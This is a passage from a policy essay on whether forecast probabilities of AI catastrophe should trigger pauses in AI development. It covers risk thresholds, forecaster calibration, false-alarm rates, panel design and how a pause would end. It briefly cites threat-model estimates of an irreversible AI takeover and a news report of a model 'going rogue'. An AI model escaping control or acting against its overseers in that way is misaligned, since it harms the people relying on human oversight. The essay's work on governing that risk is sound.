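For extinction, people disagree about L and C as much as about p. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who weighs AI's economic benefits against its dangers, and puts the highest acceptable one-off risk of extinction at 0.28%. It also finds that the planner would give up at least a tenth of all consumption every year to avoid even the low risk that the paper attributes to the sceptical AI researcher Yann LeCun.

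Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gets a very different limit by counting only the life expectancy of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years by curing diseases and ageing. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

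which holds for any risk below 97%. If AI extended life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%. The philosopher's 97% is almost 350 times the planner's 0.28%, and no forecast of p could settle that disagreement. Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations, and it compares launching immediately with never launching. When he allows for a delay, a wait of up to several years is often better, unless safety research progresses so slowly that waiting gains little. He also warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good.

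The simple rule treats the pause as a decision that a government makes once. In practice it can often wait for better evidence. Suppose that in the earlier example p is 3% and r is half, so pausing now gains $300 billion for a cost of $200 billion. A test due in a few months will show that the risk is either 9%, which has a one-in-three chance, or zero. A government that waits will pay for a pause only if the result is bad. If nothing goes wrong in the meantime, its expected gain is

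1/3 × ($900 billion − $200 billion) = $233 billion

compared with $100 billion from pausing now. But waiting can make some of the harm impossible to prevent, for instance if a company publishes a dangerous model's weights. In this example, waiting stops being the better choice once about 44% of the preventable harm would become unpreventable before the result arrives. It also has no advantage if no informative test is coming, which is the usual situation for forecasts of extinction.

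### Why fix a number in advance?

A company that has spent a billion dollars training a model has a strong motive to decide that the risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a risk limit in advance makes it harder to adjust the standard to fit the result. It also makes people more likely to act on a risk estimate, because they have already agreed on the consequence.

A limit on risk also has some advantages over a limit on capabilities. It lets regulators compare cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units, such as expected deaths. With separate capability limits, they may accidentally allow far more danger from one than from the other. A risk limit can also leave companies free to find cheaper or better safeguards. And a risk estimate can cover dangers that the designers of capability tests did not foresee, if the forecasters think of them.

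Stating the limit as a number also shows the public how much risk it would have to accept. At the AI Futures Project's example limit of 1% a month, one company would create an 11% chance of an existential catastrophe in a year, and three companies together would create a 30% chance. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite limits from other industries that range from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. The AI Futures Project sees its cap as a way to reduce a danger that it considers much higher. But if the law instead banned "unreasonable" risk, few voters would discover that it allowed far more risk than other industries' limits do.

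The main argument for acting on a forecast is that proof may come too late. A government can wait for evidence and correct its mistake if the harm is gradual, but if the harm is sudden and permanent, the evidence could be the disaster itself. Even opponents of probability triggers accept this.

### The case against coercion by forecast

The best-known opponents are two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which they reissued in 2026 with "(still)" in the title. They argue that a government in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. A ban on releasing open models, for instance, would place a heavy burden on some people because of a danger they may have good reason to doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object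 to extinction forecasts as research or as a guide for private decisions.

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past cases, a theory, or a record of accurate forecasts, and none of these works for human extinction caused by AI. Past cases don't help because there is no reference class for such an event. Theories about when advanced AI will arrive often compare its computing needs with those of the human brain, but these comparisons rest on weak assumptions and don't address whether people would lose control of the AI.

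A record of accurate forecasts doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of rare risks can be trusted, because forecasters can greatly exaggerate those risks without noticeably hurting their scores. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability and another who also knows them but never gives an estimate below 1%. They calculate that it would take around 100 million forecasts to tell which forecaster is better using a logarithmic score, and around a trillion using the Brier score.

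These totals are so large partly because the two imaginary forecasters answer different questions, and luck on ordinary events hides the difference between them. If both answered the same questions, around 100,000 forecasts scored by the logarithmic rule would be enough to tell them apart, and only about 1,000 of those would concern events rarer than 1%. That is still far more than anyone could collect about AI catastrophes.

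Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect most estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and in some circles a high p(doom) signals commitment to the cause. They add that unsure forecasters have reason to state a number near the top of their range, since a logarithmic score penalizes calling something impossible much more than exaggerating its probability.

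This last argument is weaker than it looks. A forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.001% or 1% gets the best expected score by stating the average, about 0.5%. That is close to the top of the range, but it is also the right number for a government that compares expected losses, because a 50% chance of a 1% risk is a 0.5% risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to unlimited losses is stronger. Some people include every possible future life in the loss from extinction, L. As L grows, the threshold C / (r × L) shrinks towards zero, so a pause that removes any risk would be worthwhile whether the forecast is one in a billion or 10%, and the forecast no longer affects the decision. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly sacrifice.

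### Convenient numbers

If an estimate can trigger a pause, people have a reason to influence it. Companies benefit from low estimates, and experts who already want a pause benefit from high ones, so the panel's answers would reflect both how likely its members think an incident is and whether they want a pause. Using the median limits the effect of one strategic answer, but a group of like-minded experts could still shift it.

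Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check companies' estimates or require outside assessors. They also suggest splitting the risk into steps and giving each step to a different assessor. For example, one might estimate how much AI helps an attacker to plan a biological weapon, and another how much it helps to obtain the materials. Assessors who see only one step find it harder to make the total come out at a figure they have chosen. However, they can still guess which direction would make a pause more likely, and the method is of little use if nobody knows what the steps are.

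Numbers can also make vague opinions look precise. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put p(doom) at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that about a thousand times too high for an optimist. They argue that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which officials then turn back into vague fears. A fixed trigger would prevent the second step, but a 5% trigger would cause a pause at 5.1% and not at 4.9%, even if no expert could explain the difference.

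### Does refusing a number avoid the judgement?

In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at Metaculus replies to the essay and argues that words such as "negligible" or "not urgent" also express a view of the risk, but less precisely and in a way that is harder to check. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and they recommend policies that suit "a range of possible estimates". The product manager asks how large the increase would be and what the range is.

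The claim about restrictions is the most vulnerable part of the essay, because it is itself a forecast about AI extinction. It has no more of a reference class or track record than the forecasts Narayanan and Kapoor reject. One reader made a similar point below the essay, asking whether uncertainty shouldn't apply to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor promised a fuller argument in a later essay, and it might rest on something other than probabilities, such as the benefits of letting many people study open models.

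In the example with a 5% threshold, a government that accepts the stated values of C, r and L, compares expected losses and decides not to pause is acting as if p were below 5%, even if it never estimates p. But it can reject the comparison of expected losses. A criminal court can acquit a defendant without thinking they are probably innocent, because it requires strong proof before taking away someone's freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor apply a similar burden of proof to restrictions on AI. However, a wrong decision to continue with AI might endanger everyone, which a wrongful acquittal rarely does.

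The reply from Metaculus also points out that changes in a forecast can provide a useful warning. Metaculus forecasters gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 34% chance in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers published conflicting predictions. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example shows how a number can summarise confusing evidence, though it was chosen after the event. The forecasters also had a deadline about a year away and troops that satellites could photograph. Forecasters of extinction have no comparable deadline or visible evidence, so a rise in their estimates is harder to interpret.

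### Extinction and smaller incidents

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as test results or economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on them. They also think a forecast needs less justification when the policy based on it is less drastic. Both points support using probabilities for smaller incidents.

A smaller incident usually cannot justify a pause. If an incident would cause $100 billion of damage, a $200 billion pause would cost more than it saved, even if the incident were certain and the pause sure to prevent it. A panel would have to expect more than four such incidents during the period to justify a pause that halved their number. A cheaper response can be worthwhile at a much lower probability. If $500 million of extra security testing removed a tenth of the risk of one $100 billion incident, the testing would be worthwhile if the incident's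 probability were above 5%.

Panels can therefore check their forecasts best for incidents that are mostly too small to justify a pause, and hardly at all for catastrophes that are large enough. An automatic response to forecasts of the smaller incidents is reasonable because forecasters will soon learn whether they were right and a false alarm does little harm. An automatic pause triggered by an extinction forecast would base the most disruptive response on the least reliable estimate. There is still a case for some action on extinction forecasts, despite Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism, because a reliable estimate may not arrive in time.

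### A forecast that can cancel its own trigger

A probability trigger would have another problem even if forecasters were perfectly calibrated. Forecasters estimating the chance of a catastrophe have to account for everything people might do to prevent it, including the pause that their own estimate might trigger.

Suppose that the risk is 8% without a pause and 4% with one, and that a government has promised to pause if the panel's estimate exceeds 5%. If the forecasters are sure that the pause will happen, they answer 4%. The trigger then doesn't fire, and the true risk is 8%. If they foresee this and answer 8%, the government pauses and the true risk is 4%. Each answer makes itself wrong. The only consistent answer is exactly 5%, from forecasters who think that the government is 75% likely to pause:

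8% × (1 − 0.75 × 0.5) = 5%

This answer gives the government no guidance, because the estimate stays at the limit whether the risk without a pause is 6% or 9%, and only the forecasters' expectation of a pause changes.

The problem occurs whenever the risk without a pause lies between the trigger level, T, and T / (1 − r). In the example, that range is 5% to 10%. Above 10%, even forecasters who count on the pause give an estimate above 5%, so the trigger works. If the pause removed 80% of the risk instead of half, the range would extend to 25%. The trigger can therefore miss larger risks when people expect the pause to be more effective.

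A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay used asteroids to illustrate the same difficulty. If astronomers expected space agencies to deflect every dangerous asteroid, they would estimate the chance of an impact at close to zero. The agencies would still need to prepare, since the estimate would be low only because astronomers expected them to act. Existing unconditional forecasts of AI risk may already have this problem.

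### Forecasting a world without a pause

The organisers can fix the trigger by asking what the risk would be if there were no pause. In the example, the forecasters would answer 8% whatever they expected the government to do, and the trigger would fire. If also asked for the risk with a pause, they would answer 4%. The difference is the risk that the pause removes, so a government could multiply it by L and compare the result with C, without estimating r separately.

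These questions are difficult to word. A literal conditional forecast describes the situations in which no pause would happen, and those may be unusually safe. Suppose that there are two equally likely futures. In one, alarming warnings appear, the risk without a pause is 14%, and the government pauses nine times in ten. In the other there are no warnings, the risk is 2%, and the government pauses one time in ten. If nobody ever paused, the average risk would be 8%. But nine in ten of the cases without a pause belong to the safer future, so the correct conditional forecast is only

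0.1 × 14% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.2%

The trigger would again not fire. The organisers would have to ask what would happen if something unrelated to the danger prevented a pause, such as a court ruling that the government had no power to order one. Forecasters can answer that question, but the case is imaginary and the organisers have no way to make the question resolve.

A government pause would also make the forecasts harder to score, because nobody would find out what would have happened without it. A panel that exaggerated the danger could always say that the pause worked. Only forecasts too low to trigger a pause would be tested. Observers could check the panel's accuracy on other questions, but not on the high estimates that matter most for the policy.

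For climate change, analysts can describe fairly clearly what companies would do without any policy to cut emissions. This is harder for AI. Companies already try to make their systems controllable because customers want products that do what they ask, so an estimate of the risk without a pause has to specify what safety work would continue. The reader who raised the asteroid example concluded that probabilities are useless for AI extinction. That goes too far, since the organisers could specify several levels of safety work and ask about each, but a government would still have to choose which level to use for the trigger.

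### Informing a decision without settling it

Koessler and colleagues argue that for now risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them. They would use risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds. Even if an estimate suggested that a threshold was too lax, a company could keep the threshold when it had good reason to distrust the estimate or when the capability had large benefits.

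A risk limit could also directly trigger steps short of a pause. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to tell its board or a regulator, which could then block the next step or would have to approve it first. Or the company might have to test more thoroughly, perhaps with outside evaluators. These steps are easier to justify with an unreliable estimate than a pause is, because they cost less and improve the evidence.

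The weakness of using an estimate only to inform a decision is that it may have very little effect. If developers are allowed to continue after considering a 10% estimate, they can find reasons to do so, which a fixed limit was supposed to prevent. Automatically notifying someone outside the company keeps part of the commitment to a fixed limit, because the company cannot quietly ignore the estimate. The outsider may still be too cautious or too lenient.

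Some proposals replace the elicited probability with an institution's judgement. Existential Risk Observatory's *new ai safety treaty paper out* describes a treaty under which countries would pause AI when their AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. This avoids the appearance of precision, but the institutes would still have to decide how much risk is unacceptable, and the treaty's opponents could reasonably ask what they had decided. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) reports a 2024 survey of 166 experts, who generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone and favoured several kinds of threshold for different purposes.

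### Separating ignorance from risk

Another middle position is to change what organisers ask the experts. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability hides the difference between randomness and ignorance. He gives the example of estimating the chance of rolling a star on a six-sided die after seeing only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank.

A third of the known sides have a star, so 1/3 is a reasonable probability. But only one of the six sides definitely has a star, so the evidence in favour is 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Two sides definitely don't have a star, so up to four could, which makes the Plausibility of a star 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 represents the three sides nobody has seen.

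For AI, an expert would divide 100% between certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Belief is the first share, and Plausibility is the first plus the third. Lohn derives the probability by dividing the first share by the sum of the first two. An expert who answers 25%, 75% and 0% therefore gives a catastrophe a probability of 25%. So does one who answers 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6%, despite knowing almost nothing. Both answers lead to the same decision under the expected-loss rule, but only the second gives a government a strong reason to pay for research before it decides.

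Combining experts' estimates requires a rule for handling conflict between them. Suppose one expert assigns 15% to a catastrophe, another assigns 20%, and both assign the rest to safety. The chance that the evidence of both points to a catastrophe is 15% × 20%, or 3%, and the chance that both point to safety is 85% × 80%, or 68%. In the remaining 29%, their evidence conflicts. Yager's rule counts this share as ignorance, while Dempster's rule discards it and divides the other shares by 71%, which raises the 3% to 4.2%.

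| What the experts' other 85% and 80% mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| The same | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. If they have read the same studies, Lohn recommends a form of averaging called logarithmic pooling, which gives a Belief of 5.2% in the case with unreliable experts.

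With a trigger at 5%, these methods would add choices to argue about. The same two experts' answers produce a Belief from 3% to 32%, depending on how the analyst interprets their silence and which rule the analyst uses. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange results and that experts may be no more accurate about Belief than about probability. He aims to communicate uncertainty better, not to measure the risk more precisely.

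Neither quantity would work well alone as a trigger for a pause. Plausibility is high for anything people know little about, so it would trigger pauses over many imaginary dangers. Belief stays low until there is evidence, so it could trigger a pause too late. Together they can help a government choose between responses. If Plausibility is high and Belief is low, the government should first find out more, for instance by paying for tests or requiring companies to share data. If Belief is high too, the government has evidence it can show to the people whose work a pause would stop.

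## How would such a trigger be built, and how often would it be wrong?

No government or company appears to have adopted a probability trigger for pausing AI. The closest published proposal is the AI Futures Project's limit of 1% existential risk per company per month. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company.

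The 1% limit is based on how far the United States could lower the risk alone, rather than on how much risk people ought to accept. In the project's example, assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if development runs at full speed, and at about 40% if American companies slow down as much as they can while staying ahead of China. Spread over three companies and 18 months, 40% is just under 1% per company per month. The project calls the 1% limit "enormously high" compared with aviation's, and would relax it further if China sped up.

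Other proposals leave the trigger to human judgement. In June 2026, Anthropic asked for a system in which governments and developers decide together when to slow down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI's model going rogue* reported that more than 1,200 AI company employees had signed a petition for tools to "buy time to address emerging risks". Neither report gives a probability at which work should slow down. *The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) proposes a numerical score that committees could use to restrict or shut down systems such as automated political advertising, but it rates the severity of incidents that threaten democracy, not the chance of mass deaths.

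### One trigger, part by part

The trigger below is an illustration, and other numbers could replace the ones in it.

| Part | Illustrative choice | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Event | One incident in which an AI system's actions, or its expert help to an attacker, kill at least a million people within a year; a named court decides disputed cases | Arguments afterwards about what counts |
| Horizon | The next 12 months, with a new forecast every quarter | Confusion between yearly and ten-year risks |
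| Condition | Nobody restricts AI development in response to the danger | Low forecasts from people who expect the trigger to work |
| Panel | 30 members on staggered three-year terms, who publish their employers, shareholdings, grants and views on a pause | Choosing members for the answer they will give |
| Pooling rule | The median of the members' private final answers | Choosing a formula after seeing the estimates |
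| Threshold | 1% | Moving the limit to suit the result |
| Verification | Separate staff have 14 days to check how members read the question and which reports they relied on | Acting on a misreading or a false story |
| Decision-maker | A named regulator, who must act within 30 days or publish reasons for not acting | An estimate that nobody has to answer |
| Ending | The panel's estimate of the risk if work resumes falls below 0.3%, or 12 months pass without a renewal | A pause that ends when patience runs out, or never |

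The threshold has to depend on both the harm the event would do and the cost of the action. If each death is valued at $10 million, as in Manifold's question on AI incidents, a million deaths are a loss of $10 trillion. Halving a 1% annual risk of that loss is worth $50 billion a year. The trigger could therefore start a halt to the largest new training runs if the halt cost less than $50 billion a year, but not the $200 billion pause in the earlier example.

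A yearly limit also does little to cap the total risk. Ten years at 0.9% a year never reach the threshold, but they add up to a risk of almost 9%. Gan finds the same weakness in a monthly limit. In his scenario, a developer could obey the limit for 30 months and still create a 77% chance of catastrophe, although the policies he simulates result in far less risk. He suggests capping the total risk directly with a budget. For this trigger, the regulator could add up the yearly estimates and act when the sum passes, say, 3%.

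Panel members would need to see models that companies have not released, because forecasts based only on public models would rely on old information. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the systems best at coding and research for themselves.

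The last three rows of the table cover what happens after the estimate, which companies tend to leave out of their promises. One company promises in its framework to pause development if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce. Stelling and colleagues scored this promise at only 25%, because the framework doesn't tie the pause to a clear threshold or describe how the company would carry it out.

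The AI Futures Project warns that if a government regulator makes the decision, a hostile government could misuse risk assessments to punish a company it dislikes. That is harder to do with a limit on computing power that applies to everyone. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a board of technical experts for a single national project. Congress would give the board legal authority to approve or reject the training of new models. Such a board might be harder to misuse, though whoever appoints its members could still influence its decisions.

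### False alarms and misses

If the panel's error is random with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, about two-thirds of its estimates will fall within a factor of 3.2 of the true risk. An estimate three times too high will be as likely as one three times too low.

If the true risk is 0.2% a year, the panel has to overestimate it fivefold to reach the 1% threshold. In standard deviations, that error is

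log₁₀(1% / 0.2%) / 0.5 ≈ 1.4

A normally distributed error is at least this far above zero about 8% of the time, so about 8% of rounds produce a false alarm. With four independent rounds a year, a regulator that acted on every alarm would have a 1 − 0.919⁴, or about 29%, chance of acting on at least one false alarm each year.

Requiring two consecutive rounds above 1% cuts the yearly chance of a false alarm to about 2%, but it also makes real dangers easier to miss. If the true risk is 3%, a single round falls below the threshold about 17% of the time. The first two rounds both exceed it 69% of the time (0.83²), so the stricter rule fails to fire after two rounds 31% of the time.

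| | One round above 1% | Two consecutive rounds above 1% |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm within a year (true risk 0.2%) | 29% | 2% |
| No alarm within a year (true risk 3%) | 0.1% | 8% |
| Average wait for an alarm (true risk 3%) | 3.6 months | 8.0 months |

The waits are calculated for a first round held three months after the risk rises. At 3% a year, the chance of disaster during the extra 4.4 months is 1.1%. If the action would have halved that risk and the disaster would kill a million people, the delay adds about 5,000 expected deaths.

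Delay can also make the action useless. In one version of Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause keeps the risk below a monthly limit only if it starts within a particular period of about ten weeks. If it starts earlier, researchers learn too little to protect the later models, and if it starts later, the risk has already passed the limit. A rule that takes four months longer to fire could easily miss that period.

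Averaging the two latest estimates on a logarithmic scale is a compromise. After two rounds, the average would exceed 1% in 2.4% of cases when the true risk is 0.2% (a false alarm), and would fall below 1% in 9% of cases when the true risk is 3% (a miss). Requiring both estimates to exceed 1% would reduce false alarms to 0.7% but increase misses to 31%. The average misses less often because one very high estimate can make up for one just below 1%.

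When real danger is rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose the risk is 3% in one year out of ten and 0.2% in the other nine. About 72% of alarms would then be false under the one-round rule, compared with 15% under the two-round rule. If the risk were 3% in only one year out of a hundred, two-thirds of alarms would be false even under the two-round rule.

All these results assume a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, but nobody has measured it for forecasts of AI catastrophe. If it were a full order of magnitude, one round would give a false alarm 24% of the time and miss the 3% risk 32% of the time. Errors close to the threshold matter less. With the assumed half order of magnitude, a true risk of 0.9% would set off the trigger in 46% of rounds, but acting at 0.9% is hardly worse than acting at 1%.

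### When the whole panel is wrong

Repeating a question removes only errors that change from one round to the next. If the question's wording makes everyone answer too high, or if every panel member trusts the same mistaken study, the next round will contain the same error.

Suppose the panel overstates every risk threefold, with the same random error as before. Its estimates of a 0.2% risk then centre on 0.6%, and the two-round rule gives a false alarm in 25% of years instead of 2%. Now suppose the panel understates every risk fivefold and the true risk is 3%. Its estimates again centre on 0.6%, so the rule again fires in 25% of years, but it misses a real danger in the other 75%. The panel's record would look similar in both cases, so the regulator could not tell from it which mistake the panel was making.

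If all of the error were shared and constant, every round would produce the same number, so the chance of a false alarm would be 8% however many rounds the regulator required. Independent checks would require a change in method, such as having other people recruit a second panel or giving half the members a different question format. A second panel helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes, and AI experts may share mistakes because they read much of the same research.

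### What should the number set off?

A regulator doesn't have to attach every consequence to the same threshold. It could open an investigation at a low estimate, require developers to prove safety at a higher one, and stop work only at the highest. With the same random error, each round would give these results:

| Response | Threshold | Fires if the true risk is 0.2% | Fires if the true risk is 3% |
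|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation | 0.3% | 36% | 98% |
| Developer must prove safety | 1% | 8% | 83% |
| Stop work | 3% | 0.9% | 50% |

At a true risk of 0.2%, the regulator would open about three investigations every two years. That is tolerable if an investigation means extra tests and interviews, and its findings can improve the next forecast. The limit for stopping work rarely gives a false alarm, but it misses a 3% risk half the time, so it would be dangerous as the only trigger.

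CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* finds that in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk and developers have to demonstrate that their products are safe enough. The illustrative trigger would likewise shift the burden of proof to a company before its next large training run. After a false alarm, a company with good evidence would lose only the time it takes to present that evidence.

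Good evidence may not exist. Anthropic's biology tests, for example, showed neither that the risk was low nor that it was high. If a developer has to prove safety and nobody knows how, the rule in effect stops work at 1%, even if its drafters describe it differently. The drafters could reduce this danger by stating beforehand which tests and safeguards would be enough. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* would require a positive case for safety at fixed checkpoints, without waiting for an alarm. It would also let both technical staff and leaders call an emergency pause, which is useful if a danger appears between quarterly rounds.

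Most of the 166 experts who took part in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* thought that a company should tell the public and key stakeholders when it exceeds a threshold, but they did not agree on what else it should do. The survey had no direct question about whether thresholds are a good idea, so it may overstate support for them.

How easily someone can undo the action matters as much as its size. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a proposal by more than two dozen researchers for a pause of about ten years. Manufacturers would switch from chips that can train new frontier models to chips that can only run existing ones. This would be hard for a developer to evade, but also hard to reverse if the next quarter's estimate were lower. It might be reasonable to let a panel with an 8% false-alarm rate start a three-month halt, but not to let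 it make the chip industry change what it produces.

### Adding capability tests and confirmed incidents

A regulator could combine the panel's estimate with a capability threshold. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that AI developers mostly use such thresholds as a stand-in for risk. Suppose a test wrongly reports a dangerous capability 10% of the time and misses a real one 10% of the time, and its errors are independent of the panel's. Suppose also that the capability is present when the risk is 3% and absent when it is 0.2%.

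| Rule for one round | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's estimate alone | 8% | 17% |
| Both the estimate and the test | 0.8% | 25% |
| Either the estimate or the test | 17% | 1.7% |

Requiring both a high panel estimate and a worrying test result suits a disruptive action such as a halt, and accepting either one suits a less disruptive action such as an investigation. In practice, the panel would read the test results before answering, so the panel and the tests would tend to be wrong in the same cases. Both rules would then improve less on the panel alone than they would if the errors were independent.

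*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs that exceed a fixed amount of computing power, which avoids the need for a risk estimate. It argues that AI failures are too new and unpredictable to quantify the way aviation risks are, and that tests for dangerous abilities miss unknown failures. An expert panel would regularly revise the limit, because better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. The limit would therefore depend partly on expert judgement, but checking whether a company had exceeded it would not require a new forecast. But the rule would stop harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones.

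Confirmed incidents provide firmer evidence than forecasts, but they come after something has gone wrong. An incident could trigger an extra round of the panel instead of stopping work directly, so that the forecasters can judge what it implies about the risk of much worse events. The regulator needs a reliable record of incidents to do this. Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026) reports that in October 2026, 400 scientists from 34 countries proposed a body that would set industry-wide containment standards and keep a public register of serious safety incidents. Yann LeCun declined to sign because he thinks the recent incidents mainly point to engineering mistakes, not existential risk. A register could confirm what happened even if that disagreement continued.

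### What AI researchers think of fixed limits

*Coordinated Pausing* cites an earlier survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that AI companies should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed were divided on "red lines", limits that should trigger a large response from developers or governments. People may support stopping for a serious danger and still doubt that anyone can define that danger beforehand.

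One forecasting researcher said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger behind it. A benchmark score, for example, is easy to check but may not measure what people fear. People do fear "autonomous self-improvement", but it is hard to measure. A probability trigger is an extreme case of this trade-off. It concerns the danger itself, but outsiders can check only whether the panel followed its procedure, not whether its estimate is right.

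Enforcement was another worry. One researcher at a leading company called verifying that everyone is following such rules "a nightmare", and some thought enforcement would need unjustifiable surveillance. A probability trigger doesn't make enforcement easier, because a regulator still has to find out whether companies have stopped.

A probability trigger could handle timing better than a fixed capability limit. Some participants feared that a limit set too early would block useful work and look silly in hindsight, while one set too late would be useless. A panel can change its estimate every quarter without anyone rewriting the rule. Others valued rigidity, including a former researcher at a leading company who described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". An estimate that changes with the evidence loses some of that trustworthiness because it can also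 change with the panel's mood.

Almost all the interviewees favoured measures to increase transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated AI research. Five clearly preferred such measures to rigid thresholds. These views fit better with using an estimate to start an investigation than with using one to stop work. But the interviews covered limits on automating AI research, not forecasts of catastrophe, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part.

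### How the action ends

Once work has stopped, the panel has to estimate the risk if work resumes with the safeguards that exist by then, rather than the risk without a pause, which it estimated first.

Using 1% as the limit for both starting and ending the action would make the rule unstable. If the true risk were exactly 1%, each round's estimate would be as likely to fall above the limit as below it, and companies might have to stop and restart every few months. Ending the action only when an estimate falls below 0.3% avoids most of this, but it makes false alarms last longer. If the true risk is 0.2%, the action continues for an average of 4.7 months, or about a year if the rule requires two consecutive low estimates. If the true risk is still 3%, a single round would wrongly end the action about 2% of the time.

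International agreements offer little guidance. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews treaties on warships, nuclear and biological weapons, the climate and the ozone layer. None of these treaties specifies criteria for ending it entirely, and most of their exit rules cover a country that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its goal.

Finke compares several conditions under which countries could relax a limit on the computing power used for training. A fixed end date is easy to verify but is a poor measure of whether the danger has passed. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness is a better measure but harder to verify. An absence of AI incidents is easy to verify but weak evidence, because a quiet period under restrictions doesn't show that development would be safe without them. Someone who wanted the restrictions to continue could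 also cause incidents deliberately.

An expert council could forecast the chance of extinction with and without the agreement, which is close to using the panel's estimate as the exit condition. Finke expects governments to resist this because they would see the council's judgment as a limit on their sovereignty. They may also weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the council, or accept a different level of risk. The illustrative trigger avoids part of this problem because a national regulator can renew the action or let it lapse, but an international version would not.

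Finke recommends that an international agreement last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could leave with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, for instance if a country outside the agreement started to catch up. Finke chose four months because that is the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre.

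A known end date also lets companies prepare to restart quickly. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so a company that pauses for a year resumes with four times as much. If fast progress is itself dangerous, the rush after the pause could cancel some of the pause's benefit. The exit condition should also set how quickly companies may resume, for example by letting training runs grow only gradually, with a new forecast before each increase.
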